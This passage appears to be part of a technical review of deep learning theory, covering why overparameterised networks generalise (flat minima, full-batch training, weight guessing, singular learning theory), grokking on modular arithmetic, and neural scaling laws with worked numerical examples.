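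The experiment also counts against the idea that SGD in practice reaches only a small, simple part of the set. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, a simple set could not have fitted the random labels, so the training error would have been high. An explanation therefore has to involve the data. Training may prefer a simple solution when the labels allow one, and still find a complicated one when they do not. Explicit regularisation is not enough to explain generalisation either, since removing both weight decay and data augmentation only lowered the Inception network's test accuracy from 89.05 to 85.75 per cent.

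### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

One such preference may be for flat minima. Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, found that training with large batches could reduce accuracy on new data by up to 5 per cent and led to sharper minima than training with small batches. They hypothesised, as Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) describe it in *Train longer, generalize better*, that the noise of small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima and towards flat ones, which generalise better.

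The usual argument for flatness is that the test loss looks like the training loss with its minimum slightly shifted. If the curvature is S and the shift is δ, the test loss at the training minimum is ½Sδ². For a shift of 0.1, this is 0.01 when S = 2 and 1 when S = 200.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that most measures of flatness depend on how the weights represent a function. For example, suppose a ReLU unit with two weights, f(x) = a·max(0, bx), has one training example, x = 1, with correct output 1. Multiplying a by 100 and dividing b by 100 leaves the output unchanged for every x, so the test error is also unchanged on any data. When both weights are positive, the loss is the same as for the earlier two-weight network, so this change raises the sharpness from 2 at (a, b) = (1, 1) to about 10,000 at (100, 0.01).

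The shift argument fails here because the shift also depends on the weights. Suppose the correct output in the test data is 1.1. From (1, 1), the nearest weights with ab = 1.1 are about 0.07 away, but from (100, 0.01) they are only 0.001 away. The smaller shift at (100, 0.01) offsets the higher curvature there, and the test loss is 0.005 at both points.

The objection proves that sharp solutions can generalise, but not that training reaches them. Gradient flow from small, equal weights ends at (1, 1), the flattest solution. A defender of flatness could therefore restrict the comparison to the flattest solutions. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) examines this case for two-layer ReLU networks. In some settings, flatness provably implies generalisation. In others, some of the flattest solutions generalise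 badly, and algorithms that minimise sharpness fail to generalise. In a third group, such bad solutions also exist but the algorithms still generalise, so something other than flatness must be helping them.

### Training without random batches

If batch noise were essential, full-batch training should generalise worse no matter how carefully one tunes it. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested this by training a ResNet-18 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and changing the full-batch procedure one step at a time.

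| Training | Steps | Validation accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, otherwise the same settings | 300 | 75.42 |
| Longer training and a gentler schedule | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| Gradient penalty added, learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.54 |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68 |

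Full-batch training ran near the edge of stability, and its loss sometimes jumped suddenly. Clipping gradients to a maximum norm of 0.25 made these jumps less harmful. Longer training and clipping together closed about 18 percentage points of the 20-point gap, so most of the gap came from poor optimisation.

The penalty replaces a bias that SGD has because its steps are finite. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η approximately follows gradient flow on a modified loss, L + (η/4)‖∇L‖². For L = ½x² and η = 0.1, one step of gradient descent multiplies x by 0.9. Gradient flow for time 0.1 multiplies it by 0.905 on the original loss and by 0.900 on the modified one.

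With SGD, the extra term contains the average squared gradient of the separate batches, which can stay large even when the full gradient is zero. In the earlier two-example problem, the two gradients cancel at the minimum, but the average of their squares is still positive. The penalty therefore favours solutions where the batch gradients agree. Adding this penalty to ordinary SGD made no significant difference, as one would expect if SGD already has this bias.

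These runs still used random crops and flips of the images. To remove that randomness too, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of each image in advance and kept them fixed. With this fixed set, full-batch training reached 95.11 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.20 per cent for SGD.

Random batches are therefore unnecessary, at least for this kind of image classification. But the experiment does not remove the optimiser's influence. The networks were still trained by gradient descent, the penalty was designed to imitate SGD, and both clipping and the penalty were associated with a flatter loss around the final weights.

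### Guessing the weights

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, trained networks without gradients. Their "guess and check" procedure draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, and repeats this until the network classifies every training example correctly. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 parameters, and training sets of 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The same network also has solutions that fit the training images but misclassify 10,000 test images.

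The guessed networks were about as accurate as networks trained with SGD when the two had a similar loss after normalising the weights. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would perform much better if the losses were not matched, because most guessed networks have a higher normalised loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another reason for the close match. They used 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 to produce 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 by guessing. With initial weights between −1 and 1, SGD reached 83.6 per cent test accuracy and guessing reached 82.8. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient nearly vanish as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, and SGD stops improving it. With standard initial weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. Guessing did not benefit, because rescaling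 a whole layer does not change a ReLU network's classifications.

These numbers partly support both sides. A random network that fits only 16 images classifies new ones far more accurately than chance, which contradicts the premise that typical solutions generalise badly. But SGD cuts the error from 17.2 to 3.7 per cent, and when Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks found by guessing, test accuracy improved in almost every case.

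They then varied the network's width and depth. Widening the network improved SGD's test accuracy but barely changed that of guessing, so the benefit of width in these experiments comes from the optimiser. Adding layers lowered the test accuracy of guessing, and either lowered SGD's or left it unchanged. They attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, and do not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

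Theory gives a different answer about depth for matrix factorisation. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that guessing generalises worse as width grows, so that gradient descent does better, but that guessing improves with depth. The effect of depth on guessing therefore seems to depend on the problem.

Guessing also becomes impractical on larger training sets. A random two-class labelling matches 16 labels once in 65,536 attempts on average, and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion. For larger sets, Chiang and colleagues used gradient-free searches that improve a solution step by step. These generalised about as well as SGD. However, a search that starts from one point does not sample all solutions evenly, and Chiang and colleagues did not present these results as direct evidence about volume.

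### Why simple functions may take up more room

According to the volume hypothesis, guessing weights works because simple functions occupy more of parameter space than complicated ones. Many settings of a large network's weights compute the same simple function, because most of the weights do not matter for it. A complicated function needs precise values for more of the weights.

A counting argument shows how this can lead to generalisation. Suppose each weight takes one of q values, and the network computes the correct function whenever k particular weights have the right values. A random draw then gives this function with probability at least q^(−k). A network with a test error above r fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − r)^n. On average, the bad networks that fit the data therefore outnumber the good ones by a factor of at most

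q^k·(1 − r)^n.

For q = 4, k = 20 and r = 0.1, this bound is about 30 million at n = 100, which is useless, but about 10⁻¹¹ at n = 500. The total number of weights does not appear in the formula.

In a real network, k depends on the width, because the useful units must not depend on the spare ones. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extended earlier proofs from discrete weights to continuous ones. It considers a network chosen at random from all ReLU networks of width W and depth D that fit the data to a given precision. If a smaller network of width w and depth d explains the data, the chosen network's chance of a wrong prediction on a new input is at most about wdWD/n, apart from logarithmic factors.

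The useful units have wWD incoming weights in total. With W = 1,000, D = 10 and w = 10, that is 100,000 weights, out of about 10 million in the whole network. The extra factor d is needed because continuous weights never match the small network's exactly, and small deviations can grow from layer to layer.

This account is consistent with the random-label experiment, because its guarantee applies only when a small network can fit the data, and no small network fits random labels. It is less successful with partly corrupted labels. Madhow and Wang obtain an error bound of roughly W times the corrupted fraction, so for a width of 1,000 the bound guarantees nothing once more than one label in 1,000 is wrong. Real networks did better in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where the test error rose steadily as they corrupted more labels. The guarantee also weakens as the network gets wider,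 so it cannot explain why width helps SGD.

The amount of data may explain some of the disagreement between experiments. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, compared the volumes of different minima for networks trained on between 1 and 100 per cent of MNIST. With little data, minima that generalise well existed but had small volumes, so a search was unlikely to find them. With more data, their relative volume grew. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* also notes that the conflicting experiments used datasets of different sizes. The optimiser's bias may therefore matter most when data are scarce, the only case in which guessing is feasible.

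Estimates for trained networks also fit the volume hypothesis. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the volume of the region around a network in which its behaviour stays similar. Networks that overfit and generalise badly had smaller regions. This correlation does not show whether volume led training to the networks that generalise well.

### Singular learning theory

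Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives a precise account of volume near a solution. Ordinary statistical theory assumes that the loss rises in every direction around a solution. Neural networks violate this assumption, and are called singular, because some changes to their weights leave the function the same, as rescaling the weights into and out of a ReLU unit can.

Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters near a solution whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. For small ε, it shrinks approximately like

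V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

sometimes with an additional logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A smaller λ means that more volume remains as the permitted loss gets closer to the minimum. The table gives three losses for two weights a and b between −1 and 1.

| Loss | λ | Area with loss below 10⁻⁴ | Area with loss below 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.00000003 |
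| a² | ½ | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| a⁴ | ¼ | 0.4 | 0.04 |

At an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, λ is half the parameter count, so it measures the effective number of parameters. Unlike sharpness, λ does not change under smooth, reversible changes of coordinates. For the ReLU unit, it is ½ at (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (100, 0.01), so the rescaling objection does not apply to λ.

The theory connects λ to learning through Bayesian sampling, which draws parameters at random but is more likely to draw those that give the data a high probability. With n examples and an average loss of L per example, the sampler tends to draw from regions where nL + λ ln n is small. Suppose one solution has λ = 10 and another has λ = 50 but a loss lower by 0.01. At n = 10,000, the second solution's better fit lowers the sum by 100, but its extra complexity raises it by 368, so the sampler is more likely to draw the simpler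 one. At n = 100,000, the better fit lowers the sum by 1,000 and the extra complexity raises it by only 461, so the second solution becomes more likely.

SGD may not behave like this sampler. It follows one path from one starting point and need not visit regions in proportion to their volume. In diagonal linear networks, for example, the solution depends on the scale of the initial weights. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) argue that the resemblance is close, but Peleg and Hein object that the paper's approximation requires infinite width.

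Batch noise does not make SGD a Bayesian sampler either. Huang and Deng (2026) explain in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that the noise varies with direction and with the weights, so training need not reach the equilibrium that Bayesian sampling describes. The forum post *My impression of singular learning theory* accepts that volume concentrates at singular points as the data grow, but finds no mechanism that would draw SGD to them. The local learning coefficient can still usefully measure a trained network's complexity, even if volume did not determine where training ended.

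### Language models that see each text about once

When language-model pretraining uses new text in every batch, there is almost no gap between training and test loss to explain. The loss on each batch is computed before the model trains on it, so it is already a test loss, and the average training loss tracks the loss on new text from the same source. Memorising a passage cannot lower the training loss if the passage never recurs. Repeated documents are an exception, as is fine-tuning for several passes over a small dataset.

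The ratio of parameters to data also differs. The Inception network had far more parameters than training images, while a language model trained on 20 tokens per parameter has far more tokens to predict than parameters.

Training on more text from the same source still does not determine how the model behaves on other inputs. In the earlier linear example, if all training and test inputs are multiples of (1, 2), every solution of w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 has zero test loss, however many examples there are. But gradient descent and sign descent reach solutions with different outputs for the input (2, −1), and a random choice among the solutions with both weights between −1 and 1 could give any output from −3 to 2 for that input.

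The choice of optimiser can affect how a network behaves on inputs unlike its training data, even when the test loss is as low as possible. Simply measuring how much parameter space each solution occupies may predict very little about this behaviour. The same problem arises in practice after fine-tuning, when a model can learn the intended answers but also change its answers to unrelated questions in unwanted ways.

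## Modular addition: why a network can generalise long after it has memorised

The experiments above compared finished networks, some of which generalised while others did not. On small arithmetic problems, a single network can do both in one training run. It fits its training examples early, answers new ones no better than chance for a long time, and then answers almost all of them correctly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported this delay in *Grokking* and gave it that name.

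Arithmetic modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p, as a clock does with hours. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 is 2. The addition table for p = 97 has 9,409 entries. Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on a random part of such a table and tested it on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11.

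Addition was one of twelve operations. The best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table for training. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half barely improved before step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only close to step 1,000,000. Division is closely related to addition here because every non-zero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, so dividing two of them means subtracting their exponents modulo 96. For a network that receives only symbols, this is a subtraction table with different labels.

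The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues trained networks on part of a table of rearrangements of five objects. When the training share was around 25 to 30 per cent, removing one per cent of the training data raised the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50 per cent. Five such reductions multiply the time by five to eight. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose almost together. Networks trained on one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, never generalised, even with 95 per cent of the table.

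### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 with full-batch AdamW, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs. Test accuracy rose after around 10,000 epochs. They examined the trained weights and found an algorithm that turns numbers into angles.

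1. The embedding represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Each number is now a point on a circle.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the two inputs through the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). This adds the angles. A full turn changes nothing, just as adding 113 changes nothing.
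3. The output layer gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

Modulo 7 with k = 1, one unit is an angle of 51.4 degrees. To add 5 and 4, the network adds 257.1 and 205.7 degrees, which gives 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after removing a full turn. That is the angle for 2. In coordinates, 5 is (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and the second gives 0.88 + 0.10 = 0.97 (after rounding), which are the coordinates of 2. The scores are:

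| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

Modulo 113, a single frequency barely separates the correct answer, which scores 1, from the closest wrong answers, which score 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

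Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent, so the removed parts had been slightly harmful.

### Progress that test accuracy does not show

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could use two losses to measure how much of it had formed earlier in training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output, so it falls as the algorithm forms. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only those frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorisation and rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm.

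| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400, memorisation | falls | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400, circuit formation | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000, clean-up | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The algorithm therefore formed over about 8,000 epochs, with no sign of this in the ordinary loss curves. Test accuracy jumped only when the network also lost its memorised answers, which had been interfering with the algorithm on new inputs. The sum of squared weights fell sharply during this clean-up.

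### Weight decay as a clock

The fall in the weights suggests that weight decay causes the switch. This run used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, so decay multiplies the weights by 0.999 at each step. Weights that the gradient does not rebuild shrink by a factor of e in about 1,000 steps, and by a factor of about 100 over the 4,600 epochs of clean-up. Weight decay is therefore fast enough to remove the memorised answers in that time.

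Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, proposed an early version of this account. As the weight norm increases, the training loss falls and then stays low (an L shape), while the test loss falls and then rises (a U shape). A network that starts with large weights can fit the training data immediately, but generalises only after its weight norm has shrunk. Liu and colleagues used this idea to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic.

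Varma and colleagues explained in 2023 why a smaller norm could favour the algorithm. Memorising requires a larger norm with every added example, while the algorithm requires the same norm however large the table is, so above some dataset size the algorithm fits the data with a smaller norm. They predicted that a network that had generalised would stop generalising if training continued on too few examples, and that a network trained on close to that threshold number of examples would generalise only partly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that experiments confirmed both predictions.

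However, the weight norm alone cannot be the explanation, because a homogeneous network can represent the same classifiers at every norm, as Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. An explanation must account for why training selects different classifiers early and late.

Their theorem gives such an explanation for smooth homogeneous networks under gradient flow. Training starts from αθ̄, where α is large, θ̄ is a fixed weight vector and the initial output is zero. At first, a weight decay of λ shrinks the weights while their direction hardly changes, so

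θ(t) ≈ αe^(−λt)·θ̄.

In a network of degree L, the output carries a factor of (αe^(−λt))^L. While this factor is large, a tiny change in direction is enough to fit the data. Training is then lazy, and selects the max-margin classifier for the initial tangent kernel. This stops when αe^(−λt) is close to 1, which happens at

t = (ln α)/λ.

Lyu and colleagues proved that, for any constant c between 0 and 1, the network is still the kernel classifier at (1 − c) times this value. By (1 + c) times this value, its direction has approached a KKT point of the margin problem for the full network. The switch is therefore short compared with the wait before it.

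One test of the idea trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40 per cent of the addition table modulo 97, with a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.0001. Training accuracy reached 100 per cent within a million steps, and test accuracy jumped between one million and ten million steps. At these settings, weight decay takes five million steps to shrink the weights by a factor of e, which is consistent with the timing of the jump. Larger initial weights or less weight decay delayed the jump, as the formula predicts.

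The formula was less accurate in a second test, completing a multiplication table from 5 per cent of its entries. For α = 10 it gives about 230,000 steps, but the test loss dropped after about a million. The theorem is about very large α, so it need not be accurate at α = 10.

In the most convincing test, Lyu and colleagues reversed the effect. They used a diagonal linear network, in which the early solution has a large Euclidean margin and the late one tends to be sparse. When the labels depended on only 3 of 100,000 inputs, the network generalised late. When the data could instead be separated by a classifier with a large Euclidean margin, test accuracy first reached 100 per cent and later fell to almost 50 per cent, which they called misgrokking. A late switch therefore improves test accuracy only if the late solution suits the data better than the early one.

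### Runs without weight decay

The theorem requires some weight decay, but the million-step division run used none. The table adds other runs without weight decay, from *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* by Kumar and colleagues and *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* by Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025).

| Run | Share of table used | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
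| Power and colleagues, transformer, division modulo 97 | 50% | nearly perfect close to step 1,000,000 |
| Nanda and colleagues, transformer, addition modulo 113 | 30% | no grokking |
| Lyu and colleagues, two-layer network, addition modulo 97 | 40% | perfect in the end, without a sharp jump |
| Kumar and colleagues, two-layer network with squared loss, addition modulo 23 | 90% | rises late, while the weight norm grows |
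| Prieto and colleagues, two hidden layers with softmax, addition modulo 113 | 40% | stays at chance |
| Prieto and colleagues, same network with a replacement for softmax | 40% | rises late, while the weight norm grows |

The network grokked in both runs where the weight norm grew, so grokking does not require the weights to shrink. Weight decay can still cause the switch to generalisation in runs that use it, and changing its strength changes the timing. But a general account of grokking must also explain the runs without weight decay.

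Kumar and colleagues attribute the delay to lazy training. The network first fits the training data with its initial features, which are poorly suited to the task, and learns better features later. They tested this by changing only the output scale. Reducing it eliminated the delay on addition modulo 23, on MNIST, and in a copy of the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Their account also explains why large initial weights cause grokking, since large weights also make training lazy.

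Another experiment kept the output scale fixed and varied how well the initial features suited the task. The inputs were random, and the labels were an eigenvector of the initial tangent kernel. The network generalised immediately when the labels were the top eigenvector, late when they were the 70th, and not at all when they were the 100th.

In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a small network until it had partly generalised, then copied its input embedding into a larger one. This gave the larger network better features directly, and it generalised without the delay.

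Not every such delay requires feature learning, though. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression, where the features are fixed. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a mechanism that does not depend on when the useful feature appears. In its simple model, that feature's coefficient can be close to the right value while leftover weight on irrelevant inputs keeps test accuracy low. The leftover weight resembles the memorised answers that interfered with the addition algorithm until clean-up.

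The lazy account also does not explain why some networks trained without weight decay stay at chance on test data. Prieto and colleagues traced this to rounding errors. The softmax function turns the network's scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, training keeps lowering the cross-entropy loss by scaling up all the scores, until the correct answer's exponential is far larger than the others.

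Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits. If a wrong answer's score is 17 below the correct one, its exponential is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ times as large, and rounding removes it when the computer adds the two. If this happens for every wrong answer, the loss on that example is exactly zero, and so is the gradient with respect to the correct answer's score. In 64-bit arithmetic, the gap has to reach about 37 for this to happen.

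Prieto and colleagues found that test accuracy stopped improving when these errors began, which happened later with 64-bit arithmetic. Setting the gradients for the correct answers to zero stopped generalisation in much the same way. When they replaced the exponential with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores, the network that had stayed at chance grokked without weight decay.

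Rounding errors explain why a network may never generalise, but not why it generalises late. Prieto and colleagues attribute the delay to the scaling itself, which makes up most of each gradient step after memorisation. When they removed the part of the gradient that points along the current weights, a transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 perfectly within 400 steps, without first overfitting. This is strong evidence for networks trained with cross-entropy. Scaling cannot explain the delay that Kumar and colleagues found with the squared loss, because there larger outputs overshoot the target and raise the loss.

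Prieto and colleagues also showed that a network can learn modular addition without the delay. When they represented each number as a random string of 14 binary digits instead of a separate symbol, memorising became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together.

The experiments best fit the explanation that grokking occurs when a network can easily reach a solution that fits the training data but generalises badly, and then moves only slowly towards a better one. Weight decay, the output scale and the growth of the scores all affect how slow that movement is, but none of them is the cause of grokking in general.

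### Where the Fourier features come from

Explaining why generalisation is delayed does not explain why training leads the network to represent numbers as angles at all. A network can add by rotation, but this does not imply that gradient descent will find this solution.

In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), Kunin and colleagues derive how a two-layer network with quadratic units learns modular addition. When the initial weights are very small, inactive units slowly turn towards the direction that would most reduce the remaining error. Once one becomes active, the active units quickly lower the loss, and the cycle repeats. The network therefore learns in stages, as deep linear networks do, even though it is nonlinear.

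One experiment encoded the numbers modulo 20 as shifted copies of a pattern made of three cosine waves, with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the frequencies one at a time, strongest first. The usual encoding, which gives each number its own symbol, contains every frequency at equal strength, so strength cannot explain why a network trained on it learns particular frequencies, such as 14 or 52.

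A small difference in the initial weights can determine which frequency dominates a unit. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) writes the weights of each unit as a sum of waves. To leading order, the frequencies do not interact, and a unit's output weights at frequency k change at a rate proportional to the square of its input amplitude at k. If the input and output amplitudes are similar and their phases match, an amplitude u grows roughly as du/dt = u², which is faster than exponential. If one frequency starts 10 per cent stronger than another, its amplitude diverges in this approximation when the other has grown only about 11-fold.

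This calculation sums over the whole addition table, so it involves no memorisation and no delay before generalisation. It also assumes that waves are the right way to describe the weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) criticises earlier theory for this assumption and instead derives the choice of frequencies from statistics of the training data.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) links the delay in generalisation to how two-layer networks learn features. In Tian's account, the output layer first fits the data using random hidden features, in what is called the lazy phase. The hidden units then learn useful features, at first independently and later while interacting. In this theory, the lazy phase helps feature learning because, together with weight decay, it gives the hidden units an informative gradient.

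### Delays in language-model pretraining

Grokking in the original sense requires some examples that the network sees many times and others that it never sees, but language-model pretraining passes over most text about once. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) notes further obstacles: web text mixes many domains and contains duplicates, and a model may improve on different tasks at different times. Researchers therefore have to change the definition before they can look for grokking in pretraining.

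In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) used pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". For each pair, they identified the shortest phrase that contains the contrast. They used the model's exposure to these phrases during pretraining in place of a split into training and test examples.

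Researchers observed delayed generalisation on five grammatical phenomena. After generalisation, directions in the model's activations that represent a grammatical concept also predicted more accurately whether a sentence was acceptable. This is evidence that a model can start applying a rule to new phrases some time after it handles familiar ones. It is weaker evidence for the mechanism found in modular addition, since a model could learn familiar phrases first because they are easier. To show the same mechanism, researchers would have to find the memorised answers and the general rule separately inside the model, and show that the rule replaces the memorised answers.

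### Can anyone predict the jump?

Restricted loss started to fall thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped, but Nanda and colleagues could not have used it as an early warning because they needed the finished network to define it. There are 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, and they knew which five to track only because training had ended. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers typically derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints.

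Measures that require less knowledge of the learned algorithm gave less warning that the network would generalise. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how strongly the weights concentrated on a few frequencies, which doesn't require knowing the frequencies in advance. It rose sharply only during clean-up, when test loss was already dropping. The weight norm requires no knowledge of the algorithm and began to fall earlier, but in the runs without weight decay it rose before the same kind of jump in generalisation. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general criterion for predicting when such a jump will happen.

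For networks that satisfy its assumptions, the formula (ln α)/λ predicts when the transition will happen, but not how it will affect test accuracy, which rose in one of the diagonal-network experiments and collapsed in the other. Lyu and colleagues could predict the direction because they knew which solution training would reach late and what rule determined the labels, whereas researchers usually know neither for a language model.

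## Scaling laws: predicting how fast the loss falls with more data

Sudden jumps on a single task are hard to predict, but the average loss of language models falls very regularly as developers add data, parameters or computation. Researchers call these regularities neural scaling laws. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the excess loss, and the exponents a and b determine how fast its two parts shrink.

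Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted this formula to data from the 2022 Chinchilla experiments, which many developers used to choose model sizes. They found E = 1.82, A = 478, B = 2,144, a = 0.347 and b = 0.367. With these values, the formula gives a loss of 2.53 for a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. Training on ten times as many tokens multiplies the data term by 10^(−0.367), or 0.43, which lowers the loss to 2.33.

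Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. If developers divide these optimally between parameters and data, the excess loss falls as a power of computation, with exponent ab/(a + b), or about 0.18. Ten times the computation then removes about a third of the excess.

### Fitting an exponent and deriving one

A fitted exponent summarises completed training runs, but it does not explain why the loss follows a power law or what would have to change for the loss to fall faster. A derivation should predict the exponent from something other than the loss curve.

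Fitted exponents also depend on the fitting method. A power law with no irreducible loss is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and its slope gives the exponent. If part of the loss is irreducible, the slope is the exponent multiplied by the fraction of the loss that is reducible. When half of the loss is irreducible, for example, the slope is half the exponent. For Pythia, a public family of language models, Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving the irreducible loss out of the fit nearly halved the exponent. When they fitted each model size in the Chinchilla data separately, most data exponents were between 0.3 and 0.6.

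The results also depend on whether N, the number of parameters, includes the embedding parameters. In experiments with two-layer transformers, the best model size grew roughly as the square root of computation when N included them, and as computation to the power 0.74 when it did not. This difference in counting accounts for much of the disagreement between the Chinchilla results and earlier ones from OpenAI.

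### Common skills before rare ones

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derived a power law from the assumption that a model learns many separate skills, each either fully learned or not learned at all. Suppose that each example needs one skill, and that skill k is needed with probability

p(k) ∝ k^(−(1+α)).

If every missing skill adds the same amount to the loss when it is needed, a model that has learned the n most common skills has an excess loss proportional to the sum of p(k) over all k above n. This sum is roughly proportional to n^(−α).

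Suppose also that a model learns a skill after seeing it in τ training examples. With D examples, skill k appears about D·p(k) times, so the rarest skill learned satisfies D·p(n) = τ. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), and therefore

excess loss ∝ D^(−α/(1+α)).

For α = 0.5, the exponent is 1/3. If τ is 100, a model can learn 100 skills from about 261,000 examples, and 7.6 per cent of new examples need a skill it lacks. With a thousand times as many examples, it can learn 10,000 skills, and the share falls to 0.77 per cent. The number of skills grows a hundredfold, but the excess loss falls only tenfold because the additional skills are rare. If each skill instead takes up a fixed number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the exponent for model size is α.

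Michaud and colleagues tested the model on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd or even number of ones, and the subtask frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law.

The model predicts an exponent of 0.29 for the number of training steps, but the measured value was 0.45. This is partly because learning time was proportional to p^(−0.81) instead of 1/p, so rare subtasks took less extra time than expected. Correcting the derivation for this raises the prediction only to 0.35. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model usually underestimates this exponent.

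The evidence from language is weaker still. The loss of the Pythia models fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of about 0.083, which implies that skill frequencies fall like k^(−1.08). To check this, Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients and treated each group as a skill. The group sizes fell roughly like k^(−1.24), though the exponent is uncertain by at least 0.2. On the artificial task, where the true exponent was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. The fit that gave 0.083 also left out the irreducible loss. Including it would move the expected exponent from −1.08 to about −1.16, and the grouping method is too imprecise to distinguish between the two.

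### The same calculation with a kernel

Kernel models give the same formula without assuming separate skills. Their features are frozen, and the error along each eigenvector shrinks like e^(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue. Suppose the eigenvalues λ(k) and the eigenvectors' contributions to the loss both fall like k^(−(1+α)). By time t, training has mostly removed the error along eigenvectors with λ(k) above 1/t. The number of these eigenvectors grows like t^(1/(1+α)), so the remaining loss falls like t^(−α/(1+α)). Eigenvalues take the place of frequencies here, although every example can carry information about many eigenvectors.

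In general, the exponent depends on how the eigenvalues fall and how the target is spread over the eigenvectors. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) derives such fixed-feature scaling laws from word frequencies and finds that they closely match two text collections. However, a bigram model predicts each token only from the one before it.

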